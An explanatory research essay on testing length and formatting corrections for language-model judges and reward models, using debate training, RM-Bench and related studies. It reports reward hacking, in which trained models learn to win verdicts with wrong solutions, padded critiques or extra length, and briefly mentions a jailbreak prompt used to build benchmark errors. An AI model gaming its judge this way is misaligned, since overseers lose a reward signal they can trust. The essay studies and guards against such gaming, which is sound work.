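Training a model on a judge's verdicts changes the arguments the judge reads. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They measured agreement between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the model only wrote solutions, the coefficient fell steadily as it learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept. When it also played a critic who attacked the solutions, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The judge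 did not change during training, but the reliability of its verdicts depended on what the debaters had learned to write. A style adjustment that passes every test on early arguments may therefore fail on later ones, so the analyst has to repeat the tests on new debates as training continues.

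## Reading the two tests together

A padding test and an accuracy test can give opposite results for the same adjustment, and both results can be correct. A padding test measures how strongly the judge reacts to style, while an accuracy test measures whether removing that reaction improves accuracy on a particular set of questions. The accuracy result therefore depends on the questions as well as the judge.

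The two-signal judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the side that content favours and 1.0 to the log-odds of the longer side. Content favours the correct side 70% of the time, and the longer side is correct with probability $q$. Padding the shorter argument until it is the longer one changes that side's length signal from −1 to +1, which moves the raw verdict towards that side by 2.0. The table applies two sizes of length correction to two sets of questions.

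| $q$ | Amount subtracted for length | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, adjusted | Shift from padding, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 20% | 80% | −2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 80% | 20% | −2.0 |

Subtracting 1.0, the judge's exact weight on length, makes padding harmless on both sets of questions. It raises accuracy where the shorter side is usually right and lowers it where the longer side is usually right. Subtracting 2.0 gives even higher accuracy at $q=0.2$, because the adjusted judge then always picks the shorter side. An analyst who looked only at accuracy there would choose the larger correction, and debaters could then win by leaving things out.

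Accuracy is also a poor guide to the size of a correction. In this model, if the correction subtracts anything between 0.2 and 1.8, the judge follows content and is right 70% of the time, whatever $q$ is. Over the same range, the shift caused by padding falls from +1.6 to −1.6.

### Four possible results

In the next table, an adjustment passes the padding test if the adjusted shift is close to zero, and the accuracy test if the adjusted verdicts are right more often than the raw ones.

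| Padding | Accuracy | What the result supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The correction is about the right size, and ignoring style helps on these questions | Whether the longer side is right about as often in the debates where people will use the judge |
| Pass | Fail | The correction is about the right size, but style was useful evidence, or the test was too small to find a gain | Accuracy on longer-correct and shorter-correct pairs separately, and whether debaters could produce the same style for a false answer |
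| Fail | Pass | The gain may come from the mix of questions, or the correction may be too small but still useful | The sign of the remaining shift, and whether the edits changed the content |
| Fail | Fail | Nothing in favour of the adjustment | Whether a coefficient fitted to edited debates does better, and whether the regression omits a feature the judge reacts to |

When an adjustment fails the padding test but raises accuracy, a positive shift means the correction is too small. If the shift is negative, the gain will probably disappear on questions that need long answers.

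Accuracy can also improve for other reasons, such as greater consistency. That may be why Soumik's combined prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench without reducing its preference for Markdown. When Soumik only swapped the order of the answers, 32.8% of Claude's final verdicts were ties, most of them presumably because it had contradicted itself. With the combined prompt, 12.5% were ties.

### Crossing correctness with style

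A crossed design collects the data for both tests at once. Each question has a correct and an incorrect argument, and each argument is written in several styles. The judge compares every version of the correct argument with every version of the incorrect one.

With a long and a short version of each argument, there are four pairings. Let $\ell_{LS}$ be the log-odds that the judge gives the correct side when its argument is long and the other is short, and $\ell_{SL}$ the log-odds when the lengths are the other way round. If content and length affect the verdict separately, then

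$$\text{content effect} = \frac{\ell_{LS}+\ell_{SL}}{2}, \qquad \text{length effect} = \frac{\ell_{LS}-\ell_{SL}}{2}$$

Suppose the two values are 1.4 and −0.6. The content effect is 0.4 and the length effect is 1.0, so the raw judge picks the correct side only when that side is longer. Subtracting 1.0 from the longer side's score gives 0.4 in both pairings, and the judge then picks the correct side both times, with a probability of 60%.

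The two pairings of equal length test whether the effects are separate. If they are, both pairings should also give 0.4. If the correct side gets 0.4 when both arguments are short but 0.9 when both are long, the longer versions probably contain something that helps the judge see who is right. A single length coefficient would then count part of the judge's use of content as a reaction to style.

### How RM-Bench does it

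*RM-Bench*, which has concise, detailed and Markdown versions of each answer, is the main published example of a crossed design. Its 1,327 questions cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the designers used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors into a copy. People then checked both. For mathematics and code, the designers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used answer keys and automatic tests to pick one right and one wrong answer.

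The Markdown versions are GPT-4o's ordinary answers. The designers asked the same model to remove the formatting, then to summarise the plain text. The Easy score covers pairs where style favours the correct answer, Hard covers pairs where it favours the wrong one, and Normal covers pairs with matching styles.

One example shows why style can decide these comparisons. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that named the wrong quantum effect. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

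The best model in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces a later comparison in which a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scores 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%. A judge like this has little style bias for an adjustment to remove, at least on this benchmark.

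The crossed design doesn't guarantee that the versions have the same content. In the chat questions, the correct answers average 351 tokens in plain text and 40 as summaries, so the summaries must leave out reasons or details. Part of the difference between Easy and Hard may therefore be due to content.

The difference in style between answers also varies by subject. When a concise correct answer is paired with a wrong one in Markdown, the average lengths are 40 and 489 tokens for chat but 503 and 658 for code. The proportional differences are 0.85 for chat and 0.13 for code. A length coefficient of 1.5 would therefore change the log-odds by 1.27 for chat but only 0.20 for code, so an analyst should report the results by subject.

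### Corrections scored on RM-Bench

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested two length corrections on the benchmark: the per-character penalty and the locally weighted regression that Huang and colleagues had tried on RewardBench.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrected formatting bias inside the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, to find ten features that respond to Markdown, and switched them off. For comparison, they tried a cruder method that subtracts the average difference in activity between Markdown and plain text.

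| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Skywork | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
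| Skywork | Crude subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | 52.1% |
| Skywork | Ten features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 71.5% |

The length regression almost closed the gap between Easy and Hard for GRM. For FsfairX it reversed the gap, from 39 points in favour of elaborate answers to 20 points against them. FsfairX's average stayed at 71.3%, so the average alone does not show this reversal.

The average weights Easy and Hard equally, but real debates may not contain them in equal proportions. Among pairs with different styles, if the more elaborate answer were correct 80% of the time, the length regression would lower FsfairX's accuracy from 81% to 64%. If it were correct only 20% of the time, the regression would raise accuracy from 58% to 76%.

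Shinoda and colleagues also ran the regression on RewardBench, where it looked like a clear success. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. It fell 1.7 points on pairs where the longer response was correct and rose 8.0 points where the shorter one was. The over-correction found with the crossed design didn't show up in the RewardBench results.

The crude subtraction shows why the Normal score matters. It raised the Hard score by 34 points, the largest gain on Hard in the table, but Normal fell almost to chance, so the method had damaged the reward model's ability to judge content. Switching off ten features left Normal nearly unchanged.

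Sun and colleagues also tested politeness. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their correction raised it to 66.0%. Since only the wrong answers became more polite, a judge that disliked politeness would also have done well on this test. Adding the same phrases to the correct answers in a second set of pairs would show whether the corrected judge ignores politeness or penalizes it.

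Stronger corrections tend to lower accuracy on Easy while improving it elsewhere. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the strongest setting had the best average, 70.18%, but did worse on Easy than weaker settings. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the judge has to decide and whether it should use style at all.

### Should a judge use informative style?

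At $q=0.8$ the raw two-signal judge is right more often than the adjusted one, which is a reasonable argument against adjusting it. If longer arguments are usually right, favouring them is a sensible use of evidence, especially for a judge who can't check the content.

*Patterning in Practice* gives an example of the harm that ignoring this evidence can do. It reduced a reward model's style bias by retraining the model with different weights on its training examples. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The largest loss was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these questions is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

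They traced much of the loss to the new weights, which had reduced the influence of 2,112 training examples in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Restoring these examples to their ordinary weight cut the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard. Length had been a useful clue on these questions, and the correction had removed it along with the bias.

Tan and colleagues propose that judges use a strict order of priorities, considering first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people like its style. In a debate with one correct answer, people's preferences about style would never count. But this order describes what makes an answer better, and doesn't forbid a judge from treating length as a clue to correctness, which is what the dispute is about.

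The better argument for adjustment is that debaters can change their style to win. Suppose the longer side is right in 80% of debates because honest debaters have more to explain. Dishonest debaters then learn to pad their arguments, and they write more than their opponents in one in eight of the debates where they used to write less. That lowers $q$ to 0.7, and the raw judge is no more accurate than the adjusted one. If they do this in half of those debates, the raw judge is right only 40% of the time, while the adjusted judge is still right 70% of the time.

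There is evidence that models learn to do this. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on its choices. Average answer length on AlpacaEval rose by 20% for Llama 3 8B and 28% for Gemma 2 9B. When they first corrected FsfairX with the length regression, the changes were −2% and +1%. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since scores on MT-Bench were slightly lower with the correction, but a model rewarded for length will write more even when the extra text adds nothing.

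Honest debaters can pad their arguments too, and a word limit would eventually stop both sides from adding more. If all arguments reach the limit, length no longer favours anyone, so the two-signal judge relies on content and loses the informative style even without any adjustment.

How much credit style deserves therefore depends on how easily someone with a false case can copy it. A language model can easily add words, but a quotation that a program has matched to the lease is harder to fake, even though quoting also makes an argument longer. An adjustment could treat the number of verified quotations as content rather than style, and include it in the regression so that the length coefficient doesn't absorb its effect.

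I see no good reason to ignore informative differences in style when the collection of arguments is fixed and the debaters who wrote them gain nothing from the verdicts.

When the verdicts serve as a training reward, however, losing 10 points of accuracy at the start may be worth it if the raw judge's accuracy would fall much further during training.

### A validation plan for one adjustment

The plan below is for a length adjustment to a language-model judge. The thresholds are examples, and the analyst should choose and write down the real ones before seeing any test results.

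1. Set aside 900 test questions. Fit the length coefficient on other questions, using edited debates and a double rewrite like RATE's.
2. Write a long and a short version of each side's argument for every test question, using a different rewriter from the one used in fitting.
3. Have the judge read all four pairings in both speaking orders.
4. Prepare two more versions of one side's argument. One deletes the evidence, and the other replaces it with filler of the same length.
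5. Run some ordinary debates and record how often the longer side is correct. State this mix in the plan.
6. Compare the raw and adjusted verdicts against the thresholds.

| Check | The adjustment passes if |
|---|---|
| Padding | The 90% interval for the adjusted shift lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Lost evidence | Deleting the evidence costs a side at least 80% as much, after adjustment, as replacing it with filler |
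| Accuracy at the stated mix | Accuracy rises by at least 2 points, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero |
| Longer-correct pairs | Accuracy falls by no more than 5 points |

The padding check requires an interval inside a narrow range because a small test can miss a large shift. A shift of 0.1 moves an undecided judge only from 50% to 52.5%. If shifts vary between debates with a standard deviation of 1.0, about 860 debates give an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero. Detecting a 3-point gain in accuracy takes about 870, so the same 900 questions can serve both tests.

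The check on lost evidence catches over-correction that the accuracy test may miss, as in the earlier example of a debater who gained by cutting the evidence from a 300-word argument.

Fein and colleagues estimated a length correction on 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others, with 64 answers to each. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, so the correction carried over to new prompts. However, a correlation of zero is the right target only if longer answers are no better than shorter ones.

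Sun and colleagues went further by using a different source of edits. They found the Markdown features with 500 pairs written by GPT-4.1 mini, then tested the correction on RM-Bench's answers from GPT-4o. Both models come from OpenAI and may write in similar styles, so using a rewriter from another developer would make the test stricter.

*Patterning in Practice* shows what can happen without this separation. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target for their correction and to score it. A more detailed target raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, while a simpler one lowered it by 0.4. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, the detailed target did worse, lowering the score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler one. The researchers acknowledge that RewardBench 2 was not a fully independent test, because they had also consulted it when choosing their settings.

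The plan should also say in advance what to do if the adjustment passes the padding check but fails on accuracy. One reasonable rule is to use the raw verdicts when the set of arguments is fixed and the adjusted verdicts when they will train the debaters. If the analyst changes the coefficient after seeing the results, the 900 questions become part of the fitting data, and the new version needs a fresh set of questions.
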